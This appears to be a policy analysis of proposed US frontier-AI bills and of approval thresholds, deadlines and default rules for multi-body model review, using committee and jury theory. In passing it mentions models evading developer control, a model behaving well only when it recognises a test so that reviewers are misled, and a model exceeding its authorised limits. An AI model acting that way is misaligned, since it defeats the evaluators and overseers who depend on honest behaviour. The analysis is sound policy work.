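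The AI Safety Board bill, which Cruz blocked, would give the board 45 days of access to a model. How much that access benefits the public depends on whether the developer has to wait before launching. If the developer can launch on the second day, the board can only study a model already in use. If the developer must wait all 45 days, the access works as a temporary veto over every model, including those in which the board finds nothing wrong.

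### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been pitching its own bill to lawmakers. According to CNA's account of the report, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

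Commerce and the judge would therefore both have to agree to a block. This would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, and several critics suspected such a grudge in the case of Fable 5. But a dangerous model would stay available if either one hesitated. Judges have no laboratories, so they would have to rely on evidence from Commerce and the developer.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone. He also considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The reported terms support that judgement. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary suspend a model before defending the decision, requires evaluators to hold a revocable licence, and covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. The reported list of dangers in Anthropic's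 draft contains only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

A more general objection is that a regulated company should not write the threshold at which the government may stop it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making suspensions difficult, since it lost two models to a suspension in June. However, the figures in its draft, $1 billion or more than 50 people, had already appeared in the FRONTIER Act three months earlier and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The objection is stronger against the draft's choice of dangers and its requirement for a judge, which have more effect on how often the government could act.

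Industry has also influenced the FRONTIER Act. Amuse on X, citing the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists backed some of its provisions. A company's support does not make a provision bad, but lawmakers should ask each developer which of its past or planned models the threshold would cover.

### How much harm has to threaten

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each part of this definition excludes some dangerous models.

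The words "single incident" may exclude the most harm. Suppose a model helps criminals attack 200 hospitals separately, causing $10 million of damage each time. The total is $2 billion, but no incident comes near the threshold. Cyber capabilities can easily cause such scattered harm because many unconnected people can use the same model. The Secretary could argue that one flaw exploited everywhere at once is a single incident, but would struggle to say the same of 200 separate crimes over a year.

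The bill also doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". A 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion. An official might treat the first as negligible because it probably won't happen, or as decisive because the damage would be so large. "Imminent" is similarly unclear, since the bill defines it only as "present or impending".

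Another clause addresses an argument Anthropic made in June, that other public models could do the same thing as Fable 5. Under it, information does not count towards a catastrophic risk if people can get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook under this exclusion, but not a rival's model. This prevents companies from using one another's dangerous releases to justify their own, but it could also let the Secretary suspend one model while equally capable ones stay on sale.

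### An evaluator's warning ten days before launch

A hypothetical case shows how differently the five proposals would work. Ten days before a launch, an evaluator finds that the model can break into power stations' control software. The developer's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to use the model this way.

How much danger this percentage implies depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 percent after 20 attempts and 95 percent after 60. The danger is much smaller if the developer bans users after two or three failures, or if the safeguards always stop the same requests and the ones that get through are harmless. The evaluator would have to establish which of these was true before anyone could apply any of the proposed standards.

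Under the FRONTIER Act, if the evaluator judged the risk catastrophic and imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary within three days, leaving a week before the launch. The Secretary could suspend the whole model or impose a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cyber functions from the public until the safeguards improved. If the finding was a false alarm, the developer could lose up to 45 days without access to a court.

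The ordinary procedure would be too slow if the evaluator thought the safeguards inadequate but the danger not imminent. If the finding overturned its earlier favourable assessment, the evaluator would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer would then have 21 days to send the government its response and the evaluator's opinion of that response. The exchange could end 28 days after the finding, or 18 days after the launch, and the procedure does not require the developer to delay the launch. Fathom is right to ask for earlier tools, because most worrying findings will probably fall short of an emergency too.

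Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could not act before the launch, because a test finding is not an incident. If someone later used the model to disable a power station, the Secretary could order the model shut down once the attack had killed 10 people or caused $100 million in damage, provided the attack counted as conduct the developer or operator did not intend.

Under the Senate draft, the Commerce Secretary could ask the developer to prove that its precautions were reasonable. The developer would point to the 95 percent figure, and the Secretary might answer that Anthropic's repaired classifier stopped over 99 percent of attempts with the Amazon technique. The comparison would be imperfect, because the 99 percent figure covers one known technique. If the government blocked the model anyway, the developer could go to court. Whether all this could happen within ten days depends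 on details the senators had not settled.

**AI Safety Board bill.** If the board's 45 days began on the day of the finding, they would end 35 days after the planned launch, so the board could finish before the public got the model only if the developer had to wait.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator's 72 hours to report would start when it completed its assessment, so an evaluator that found the problem halfway through might report it only after the launch. If the evaluator reported promptly, Commerce would have about a week to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, but a judge faced with the 95 percent figure and two sets of experts might well want longer, and the developer could launch before the judge ruled.

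The FRONTIER Act offers the best chance of stopping this model in time if it is dangerous. It also carries a substantial risk of holding back a safe model, and it leaves that decision to one political appointee. A judge would be a good check on this power if the Secretary could suspend a model for a week or two and then needed the judge's consent to continue. That would combine the speed of the House bill with the main safeguard in Anthropic's.

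### Whether federal law should replace state law

Most of these proposals would also remove powers from the states. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or override, state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate those who use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy.

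The clause also covers rules that require a developer to obtain outside certification or "other approval" before release, so a state could not add itself as another body whose consent a developer needs. This would prevent a single state from holding back a safe model across the country. But if the federal government missed a danger, or chose to ignore it, no state could fill the gap with its own rules in these areas.

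The FRONTIER Act's timing could also create a gap in which developers have fewer duties than they do now. Read literally, the Act would override state rules from the day it became law, but developers would have a year to publish the required safety framework and arrange their first audit. They would not have to hire a licensed evaluator until later still, a year after the first suitable evaluator got a licence. Delaying pre-emption until the federal duties apply would close this gap. The pre-emption clause is also unclear about existing laws, because it forbids states to enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its law, in force since January 2026, is no longer new.

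The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, while the AI Kill Switch Act would not. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority if there was no strong federal law. Its draft is consistent with that position only if the draft is strong enough, and Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act raises doubts about whether it is.

Trahan has since moved towards a compromise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict. This federal minimum would let states demand more evidence from developers, but it would not create the single national standard that Obernolte wants.

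### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the five had become law. The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte because he had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

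Lieu planned to keep pressing for the AI Kill Switch Act. The Senate negotiators seemed close to a deal in September, when *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear within a week. In November, Cruz still only hoped that the next Congress would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Anthropic's draft cannot become a bill until a member of Congress introduces it.

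AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a law or on pre-emption. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. A law will therefore probably need substantial Republican support, which makes it harder for Trahan to go ahead without Obernolte.

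## Choosing how many approvals a release needs

A law or agreement that has several bodies review a model must also set an approval threshold. This is usually written as *k* of *n*, meaning that a release needs the consent of at least *k* of the *n* bodies. Unanimity, or *n* of *n*, gives every body a veto. A supermajority such as four of five requires more than a simple majority but lets the other bodies outvote a lone objector. At the lowest threshold, one of *n*, any single body can approve a release.

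The American bills mostly avoid this choice because they leave the decision to one official, or to an official and a judge. The question came up for OpenAI in June 2026, when Lutnick reportedly warned the company not to go ahead with GPT-5.6 until more agencies had signed off. If each agency independently approves a safe model 90 percent of the time, the chance that all of them approve it is 81 percent with two agencies, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten.

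### Five reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how the threshold affects a committee that has to accept good projects and reject bad ones. Their formula applies equally well to models. If *n* reviewers judge a model independently and each approves it with probability *p*, then

P(at least *k* approve) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = *k*, *k* + 1, …, *n*

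where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. Reviewers with any skill have a higher *p* for safe models than for dangerous ones, so the formula gives a different result for each.

Suppose five reviewers each independently approve a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. All five approve a safe model with probability 0.9⁵, or 59.0 percent. Exactly four approve it with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 32.8 percent, because any of the five could be the one who refuses. If a release needs at least four approvals, a safe model therefore passes 91.9 percent of the time, and a dangerous one passes with probability 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.67 percent.

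The last two columns of the table assume that 1,000 models come up for review and that 5 percent of them are dangerous.

| Approvals needed | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | False refusals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.03% | 389 | 0.02 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.67% | 77 | 0.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 8 | 2.9 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 26% | 0.4 | 13 |
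| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 67% | 0.01 | 34 |

A single reviewer would make 95 false refusals and 10 false approvals. Requiring approval from three of five reviewers leads to fewer errors of both kinds, because five independent judgements provide more evidence than one.

### What each further approval costs

Raising the threshold from three approvals to four prevents 2.56 false approvals and causes about 69 false refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a false approval does more than 27 times as much harm as a false refusal. Raising it from four to five prevents another 0.32 false approvals and causes 312 more false refusals, so unanimity is better only if that ratio is more than about 970. Three of five is the best rule for ratios between about 0.75 and 27, and four of five for ratios between 27 and 970. Above about 35,000, refusing every model is better than requiring all five approvals.

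These ratios are also the odds that a model is safe. There are 27 safe models for every dangerous one among those with exactly three approvals, and about 970 among those with exactly four. A reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one, and 8 times as likely to refuse a dangerous model as a safe one. Each extra approval also means one fewer refusal, so it multiplies the odds by 4.5 × 8, or 36. Someone who sets the threshold at four is judging odds of 27 to 1 too low for a release.

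The right threshold depends on how dangerous the model is and on the stage of release. A developer can end a limited preview, so a mistake there does less harm, and approval from three of five bodies may be enough. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to require four or five approvals for the same model.

The right threshold also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. Sah and Stiglitz prove that a committee should require more approvals when it faces a worse set of projects. If 20 percent of models were dangerous instead of 5 percent, requiring four of five approvals would become better than requiring three once *A* was about 6 times *R*, and requiring all five would become better than requiring four once *A* was about 205 times *R*. A threshold that was right one year could be too low a few years later if a larger share of new models were dangerous.

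### Adding reviewers

Adding a reviewer makes approval harder if the rule is unanimity, but easier if the threshold stays the same, because the developer has one more chance to get an approval. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. For the reviewers in the example, it rises by about seven for every twelve new reviewers.

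With ten such reviewers and a threshold of seven, 98.7 percent of safe models and 0.09 percent of dangerous ones pass. Both rates are better than with five reviewers and a threshold of four. A large enough group of independent reviewers would make almost no mistakes, but reviews cost money and few people are qualified to do them.

Bodies can do fewer reviews by working in sequence, so that each one sees only the models that the previous one approved. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. It lets through the same models as unanimity. With five reviewers, a dangerous model goes through an average of only 1.2 reviews, and a safe model goes through 4.1. However, reviews in sequence usually take longer than simultaneous ones.

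In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one body accepts it. Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), judged the conditions under which polyarchies do better to be more plausible than those under which they do worse. That view is reasonable for ordinary business projects, where a society gains from letting many people try their ideas, but it is a poor guide to dangerous models. In the five-reviewer example, requiring only one approval is the best rule only if a false refusal does about 48 times as much harm as a false approval.

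### When reviewers make the same mistake

All these results assume that the reviewers err independently. Suppose instead that in 30 percent of cases all five rely on the same evidence, such as a test report from the developer, and so vote the same way. Suppose also that this evidence misleads them as often as a single reviewer errs, which is 20 percent of the time. The shared evidence then leads all five to approve 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, of the dangerous models, and no threshold can bring false approvals below that figure.

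In the other 70 percent of cases the reviewers judge independently, as before. Overall, unanimity lets through 6.02 percent of dangerous models, compared with 6.5 percent when four of five approvals are required and 10.1 percent when three are. With fully independent reviewers, moving from three of five to unanimity cut false approvals by a factor of 181. Now it cuts them by only 40 percent, and unanimity still holds back almost a third of the safe models.

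Shared evidence also removes the case for unanimity. With independent reviewers, unanimity was the best rule once *A* exceeded about 970 times *R*. With shared evidence, refusing every model does less harm than any of the five thresholds once *A* exceeds about 270 times *R*. If *A* is 1,000 times *R*, for example, the total loss per 1,000 models is about 3,300*R* under either unanimity or four of five, and 950*R* if nothing is released. People who put *A* that high relative to *R* should insist on better evidence before holding a vote.

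Making the reviewers more independent can reduce both false approvals and false rejections, which no change of threshold could do. If the reviewers relied on the same evidence in 10 percent of cases instead of 30, false approvals under a four-of-five rule would fall from 6.5 to 2.6 percent, and slightly more safe models would pass. A scheme can promote independence by giving each body its own access to the model, having the bodies use different test methods, and paying for at least some tests that the developer did not design.

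The risk that reviewers will make the same mistakes is high for frontier models, because most reviewers get much of their evidence from the developer. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would also mislead every reviewer whose tests it recognised. Anthropic says several groups of testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, but their results count as separate assurances only if the groups searched in different ways.

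A split vote can be more reassuring than a unanimous one, because a single refusal proves that the reviewers were not all relying on the same evidence. In the example with shared evidence, 0.46 percent of the models that all five reviewers approve are dangerous, compared with 0.10 percent of those that exactly four approve.

Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* finds an extreme form of the same logic in the Sanhedrin, the capital court of Talmudic law, which freed the accused if all its judges voted to convict. Dewan explains this rule as protection against a powerful person who controls the whole bench. A court under such control convicts unanimously whether or not the accused is guilty, so a single dissent shows that no one controlled the whole bench. A 1.1 percent chance that someone has forced all five reviewers to approve is enough to make four approvals better evidence of safety than five.

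Copying the Sanhedrin's rule would be absurd for AI, because it would hold back the 59 percent of safe models that all five honest reviewers approve. The court's voting order is more useful, because the most junior judges voted first, before they could defer to their seniors. Reviewers of a model could submit their findings before learning what the White House or the other bodies think.

### The most optimistic or the most cautious body decides

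*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies what happens when any one of several actors can go ahead alone. Each wants to act only if the result would be good for everyone, but estimates the value of that result with some random error, so the actor with the highest estimate decides for all of them. If each actor has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one of *N* actors takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

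If the true value of a step is −1, measured in units of the typical error in an estimate, a single actor wrongly takes it 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the probability that at least one takes it is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent, even if none of them is selfish or biased.

The same could happen if five companies with similar models were each deciding whether to publish the weights. If one underestimated the danger and published, the other four could not make up for it by holding back. A law that let developers choose among five evaluators, and try another after a refusal, would also require only one approval out of five in practice.

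Vetoes create the opposite problem. When every member of a group can block a step, the member with the lowest estimate of its value decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. In their model, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of five bodies with vetoes blocks a release with a true value of +1, even if all five want only the common good.

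A majority vote is close to optimal in their simulations because it follows the middle estimate. Letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, also removes the group's bias towards acting or blocking. But it exposes everyone to that member's errors, which is the main risk when one body, such as the European Commission, decides alone.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. They answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, builds on their concession. The historical case for acting alone is strongest for steps that others can reverse if they go wrong, and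 much weaker for letting any one company publish the weights of a dangerous model.

### Why unanimity can hide doubts

Another remedy in the same paper is for each actor to ask what it would mean if its own judgement were decisive. Someone who can act alone is decisive only if everyone else has decided against acting, which is a reason for more caution. In one version of the model, an actor in a group of two should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and an actor in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1. By symmetry, if four bodies each hold a veto, each should block a release only if its estimate is below −1.

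This is sensible advice for a single reviewer, but it can defeat the purpose of requiring unanimity. Suppose the five independent reviewers must all consent, and they agree that a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. One of them finds something worrying. This reviewer's refusal matters only if the other four approve, since otherwise the model is blocked already. If the others approved because of their own evidence, the model has four favourable findings and one unfavourable, and the odds that it is safe are about 970 to 1. That is well above the 100 to 1 needed to justify approval, so the reviewer should approve despite the worrying finding.

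If all five reason like this, an approval is no longer a reliable sign of what the reviewer found. Reviewers with worrying findings end up approving about 20 percent of the time, and none of them could do better by changing strategy. Dangerous models pass 0.62 percent of the time, 19 times as often as when everyone votes honestly, while a third of the safe models are still held back. Requiring four approvals out of five, with honest voting, lets through almost the same share of dangerous models (0.67 percent) and many more of the safe ones.

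Adding reviewers makes the results worse. With ten reviewers, those who have worrying findings approve more than half the time, because each is more confident that someone else would have caught a real danger. The rule then passes 0.98 percent of dangerous models and 62 percent of safe ones. That is more dangerous models and fewer safe ones than with five reviewers when four must approve.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) discovered this effect in *Convicting the Innocent*, using a model of juries in which a conviction corresponds to a release. They showed that unanimity can make both kinds of error likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. Sah and Stiglitz had concluded that reviewers who vote strategically would follow their evidence, but they compared only strategies that respond to the evidence in some way, and did not consider approving regardless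 of it.

A lower threshold can remove the incentive to hide doubts. When a release needs four of five approvals, one reviewer's refusal matters only if exactly three of the others approve. A model with three favourable and two unfavourable findings has odds of only 27 to 1, below the 100 to 1 that the reviewers require. A reviewer with a worrying finding therefore refuses, and one with a favourable finding approves. In this example, the threshold that gives the best results also gives reviewers good reason to vote honestly.

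Some people do vote this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each person private evidence. When conviction required unanimity, many voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence. The groups' decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. Contrary to its prediction, groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule.

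### What discussion changes

Real jurors can talk to each other, and if they cannot agree, the result is a mistrial instead of an acquittal. The jury model leaves out both features. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each to the model separately. In both cases he found general conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule.

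A model review could treat a split vote like a mistrial by requiring more testing instead of issuing a final refusal. A reviewer could then express a doubt without permanently blocking a model that everyone else considers safe. Whether this works depends on what happens while the tests continue and what happens if the reviewers still disagree afterwards.

Coughlan's argument about discussion is harder to apply. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* shows that unanimity supports a full exchange of information only if everyone knows that all members always want the same thing. Reviewers of frontier models do not meet this condition. An intelligence agency may want to keep a model for its own use, and an evaluator may want more work from the developer. Either could withhold a finding that would persuade the others to vote against its wishes. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen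 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

Discussion may also make the threshold less important. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) proves that when members can discuss a decision before voting, a wide range of voting rules can produce the same outcomes. In theory, members who have shared their evidence and agreed on a decision can all vote for it. In a group of five with a threshold of two, three or four, changing one member's vote would then not change the result.

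*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in the laboratory. Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different results, much as theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced the differences and improved decisions under every rule, including in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

The threshold can still affect how long reviewers look for evidence. In the theoretical model in *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues), rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and simple majorities are more vulnerable to impatient members. This is a good argument for requiring a supermajority when some reviewers are under pressure to approve a launch.

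Reviewers of AI models would find it harder to talk to each other than laboratory volunteers do, because the tests under Trump's June order are classified and government testers could not tell most outside evaluators what they had found. Discussion can also spread one body's mistake to the rest. A reasonable compromise is for each reviewer to record its finding first, then discuss it with the others and vote.

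### How well the theory fits AI reviewers

No one has published measurements of how often reviewers would wrongly approve or refuse a frontier model. The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 are invented, and small changes to them matter. A government could estimate the real figures by giving reviewers test models, some harmless and some with planted dangers, and counting their mistakes. The same exercise would show how often several reviewers miss the same danger, which may be even more useful.

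The error rates may also change with the number of reviewers. A body that knows four others will check the model may check it less carefully. If each reviewer's chance of approving a dangerous model rose from 0.2 to 0.4 for this reason, a four-of-five rule would let through 8.7 percent of dangerous models instead of 0.67 percent. Publishing each body's vote and reasons would help, because others could see which reviewers had been careless.

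All of the formulas above assume that the reviewers want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis considers bodies that want different things. He argues that policies are harder to change when more bodies can block a change and when their aims are further apart. Adding a body with a veto makes no difference if its preferences lie among those of the existing veto holders.

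The public does not have a model until it is released, so an extra body with a veto and unusual aims would hold back more models even if every reviewer had perfect information about the dangers. Better tests would not reduce the refusals that result from those aims. For example, more evidence that Mythos was safe would not have satisfied the officials who wanted to keep enough computing power for the government.

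### Vetoes limited to a body's own field

The five-reviewer example also assumes that every reviewer is equally good at spotting every danger. In practice, a biologist may know little about a model's hacking abilities. Suppose instead that each of the five reviewers specialises in a different danger, and that each dangerous model poses only one of these dangers. The specialist in that danger approves the model with probability 0.2, but the other four miss the danger and each approve it with probability 0.9, as they would a safe model.

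Equal votes then work very badly. If a release needs three of five approvals, 95.7 percent of dangerous models pass, because the other four bodies usually outvote the only one that understands the problem. Requiring all five approvals would stop most of them but, as usual, would also block many safe models.

Each body could instead have a veto that covers only its own field. The cyber agency could stop a model because of its hacking abilities, but not over biology or politics. The table is based on the assumption that half of the mistaken refusals concern matters outside a body's field, so the limit removes them. Each body then has a 95 percent chance of approving a model that poses no danger in that body's field.

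| Rule | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Equal votes, 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 71.4% |
| A veto for each body on any ground | 59.0% | 13.1% |
| A veto for each body in its own field | 77.4% | 16.3% |
| A panel of three specialists in each field, two of whom must approve | 96.4% | 10.1% |

Limited vetoes let through slightly more of the dangerous models than unlimited vetoes do, and many more of the safe ones. The panels do better on both counts because no single specialist's error can block or release a model. Sah and Stiglitz describe a similar arrangement, a committee divided into subcommittees that must all approve. They note that the best such design never does worse than a simple committee, as long as conditions stay as the designer expected. However, the panels in this example need 15 specialists instead of five, and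 the figures depend on panel members making independent mistakes, which they may not do in a small field where everyone trained in the same few laboratories.

Limiting the grounds for a veto also makes the veto harder to misuse. Under such a limit, the White House's worry about computing power would not have counted as a cyber objection to Mythos, and Chinese regulators could not refuse a model for its political answers. The limit only works if a body has to state which danger it has found and someone else can decide whether that danger falls within the body's field.

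The main weakness is that somebody has to list the fields in advance. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay reliably within its authorised limits might not have counted as either a biology or a cyber danger. Other dangers could span two fields, and each body might find its part too small to justify a refusal. A scheme could cover such cases by also requiring three of the five bodies to approve the model as a whole. With reviewers like those in the first example, that extra vote would by itself hold back fewer than 1 percent of safe models.

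## Setting deadlines and deciding what silence or deadlock means

The committee calculations assume that every reviewer eventually answers, and they don't account for how long that takes. The release date depends on whether the bodies work one after another or at the same time, and on how many of them the developer has to wait for. A scheme with a deadline also needs a default outcome if the deadline passes without a decision.

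### How the form of review sets the date

Suppose five reviewers take 10 days each on average, and their times are independent and exponentially distributed. Many reviews then finish quickly, and a few take much longer. A reviewer who is still working needs another 10 days on average, however long the review has already taken.

If the five reviewers work one after another, they take 50 days on average. If they all start on the same day, the first answer arrives after 10/5 = 2 days on average, because any of them could finish first. Four reviewers are then still working, so the second answer takes another 10/4 = 2.5 days. The third takes 3.3 more days, the fourth 5 and the last 10.

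| Form of review | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 50 days | 18% |
| In parallel, waiting for all five | 22.8 days | 77% |
| In parallel, waiting for any four | 12.8 days | 98% |
| In parallel, waiting for any three | 7.8 days | 99.9% |

The slowest reviewer adds 10 of the 22.8 days because review times vary so much. If every review took exactly 10 days, a developer would wait 10 days whether it needed three answers or five.

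The answers counted in the table may include refusals. A developer that needs four approvals and gets one refusal among the first four answers has to wait for the fifth. If each reviewer approves a safe model 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, safe models that pass take an average of 9.6 days with a threshold of three, 15.7 days with a threshold of four and 22.8 days under unanimity.

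These figures also assume that a review takes equally long whether or not the reviewer finds a problem, but a reviewer who sees something worrying will probably run more tests. If a model is released as soon as three bodies have approved it, the two still reviewing it may be the ones that have found a problem. A simple precaution is to let any reviewer report a suspected danger before finishing, and to hold the release for a few days when one does.

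### When a reviewer does not answer

If silence means approval, an agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines loses its veto. Developers then benefit from keeping the agency busy, for example by submitting thousands of pages of evidence or several versions of a model at once. An agency that expects this may refuse any model it has not finished reviewing, which protects the public, but the developer learns nothing about the model from the refusal.

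If silence means refusal, the agency never has to give a reason. An official who dislikes a company can hold back its model by doing nothing, and a court has no reasoning to examine. As Loesel describes it, China's registration of AI services has this weakness. The agency also has little reason to hire more reviewers, since the developer is the one harmed by the backlog.

The next table shows both effects for a release that needs four of five approvals within 30 days. Reviewers who answer in time approve 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. When the average review time rises from 10 days to 30, perhaps because several developers submit models in the same month, each reviewer's chance of missing the deadline rises from 5 to 37 percent.

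| Average time per reviewer | Silence means | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Approval | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| 10 days | Refusal | 84.5% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | Approval | 96.5% | 18.0% |
| 30 days | Refusal | 28.5% | 0.1% |

With no deadline, 91.9 percent of safe models and 0.67 percent of dangerous ones would pass. The default rule makes a modest difference while reviewers keep up with their work, but largely decides the outcome once they fall behind. If 5 percent of models are dangerous and the reviewers are overworked, treating silence as refusal is better only if approving a dangerous model does more than about 72 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. This figure somewhat overstates the harm of refusing by default, because reviewers could still approve a model after the deadline.

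A scheme can limit abuse of either default. If silence means refusal, the law can let the developer go to court the day after the deadline and require the agency to explain itself there. If silence means approval, the law can let the agency extend the deadline once, with written reasons. A scheme could also ignore silent bodies and count only the votes cast, but it would then need a minimum number of votes so that two of five reviewers couldn't decide the outcome just because they answered on time.

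### Deadlock over genetically modified crops

Reviewers can also all answer in time and still reach no decision. This happens regularly when the European Union decides whether to allow genetically modified (GM) crops. The governments vote by qualified majority, which takes at least 55 percent of the member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The procedure has four steps:

1. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the crop's risks.
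2. If the crop appears safe, the Commission submits a draft authorisation to a committee of the member states. A qualified majority can adopt or reject it.
3. If there is no qualified majority either way, the result is "no opinion". The Commission may then take the draft to an appeal committee, which also represents the member states but at a higher level, as EUbusiness explains.
4. If the appeal committee reaches no opinion either, the Commission adopts its own draft.

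In practice, the fourth step determines the outcome. According to a Commission text on EU Monitor, the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM authorisation since the present rules took effect under a 2003 regulation. *Commission authorises 17 GMOs* (2015) reports that the Commission authorised 17 GM products for food and animal feed and two GM cut flowers on a single day in 2015, all after "no opinion" votes in both committees. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported that the Commission authorised or renewed seven crops in the same way on another occasion.

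The European Parliament has objected just as regularly, but its objections do not bind the Commission. In *Thirty six objections and counting*, Greens/EFA, a party group that opposes these crops, counted 36 objections from December 2015 onwards. In 34 of those cases, the member states had failed to reach a qualified majority in favour.

LSE's *How EU member states have tried and failed to reach agreement* (2017) attributes the repeated deadlock to deep divisions among the member states. The default rule may also make it easier for them to stay divided. A government that expects the Commission to approve a crop anyway can abstain or vote against it to please its voters, without losing the imported feed its farmers use.

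A reasonable defence of the rule is that EFSA has found these crops safe, so the default puts the scientific assessment ahead of political disagreement. The Commission has nevertheless disliked taking the blame. According to CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit*, Jean-Claude Juncker promised to review the system when he became Commission president.

A default can reverse a voting threshold. Under this arrangement, deadlock leads to approval, so opponents of a GM crop need a qualified majority to block it, even though the rules formally require a qualified majority in its favour.

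The same reversal would be dangerous for AI models. Suppose that four of five reviewers must agree either to approve a model or to refuse it, so that two or three approvals mean deadlock. If deadlock counts as refusal, 0.67 percent of dangerous models pass, as under an ordinary four-of-five rule. If it counts as approval, two approvals are enough, and 26 percent pass.

Deadlock also suggests that a model may be dangerous. In this example, the reviewers deadlock over 8 percent of safe models and 26 percent of dangerous ones. If 5 percent of all models are dangerous, 14 percent of the deadlocked ones are. This is a good reason to treat deadlock differently from silence, which may only mean that a reviewer was busy.

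### Drug approvals just before a deadline

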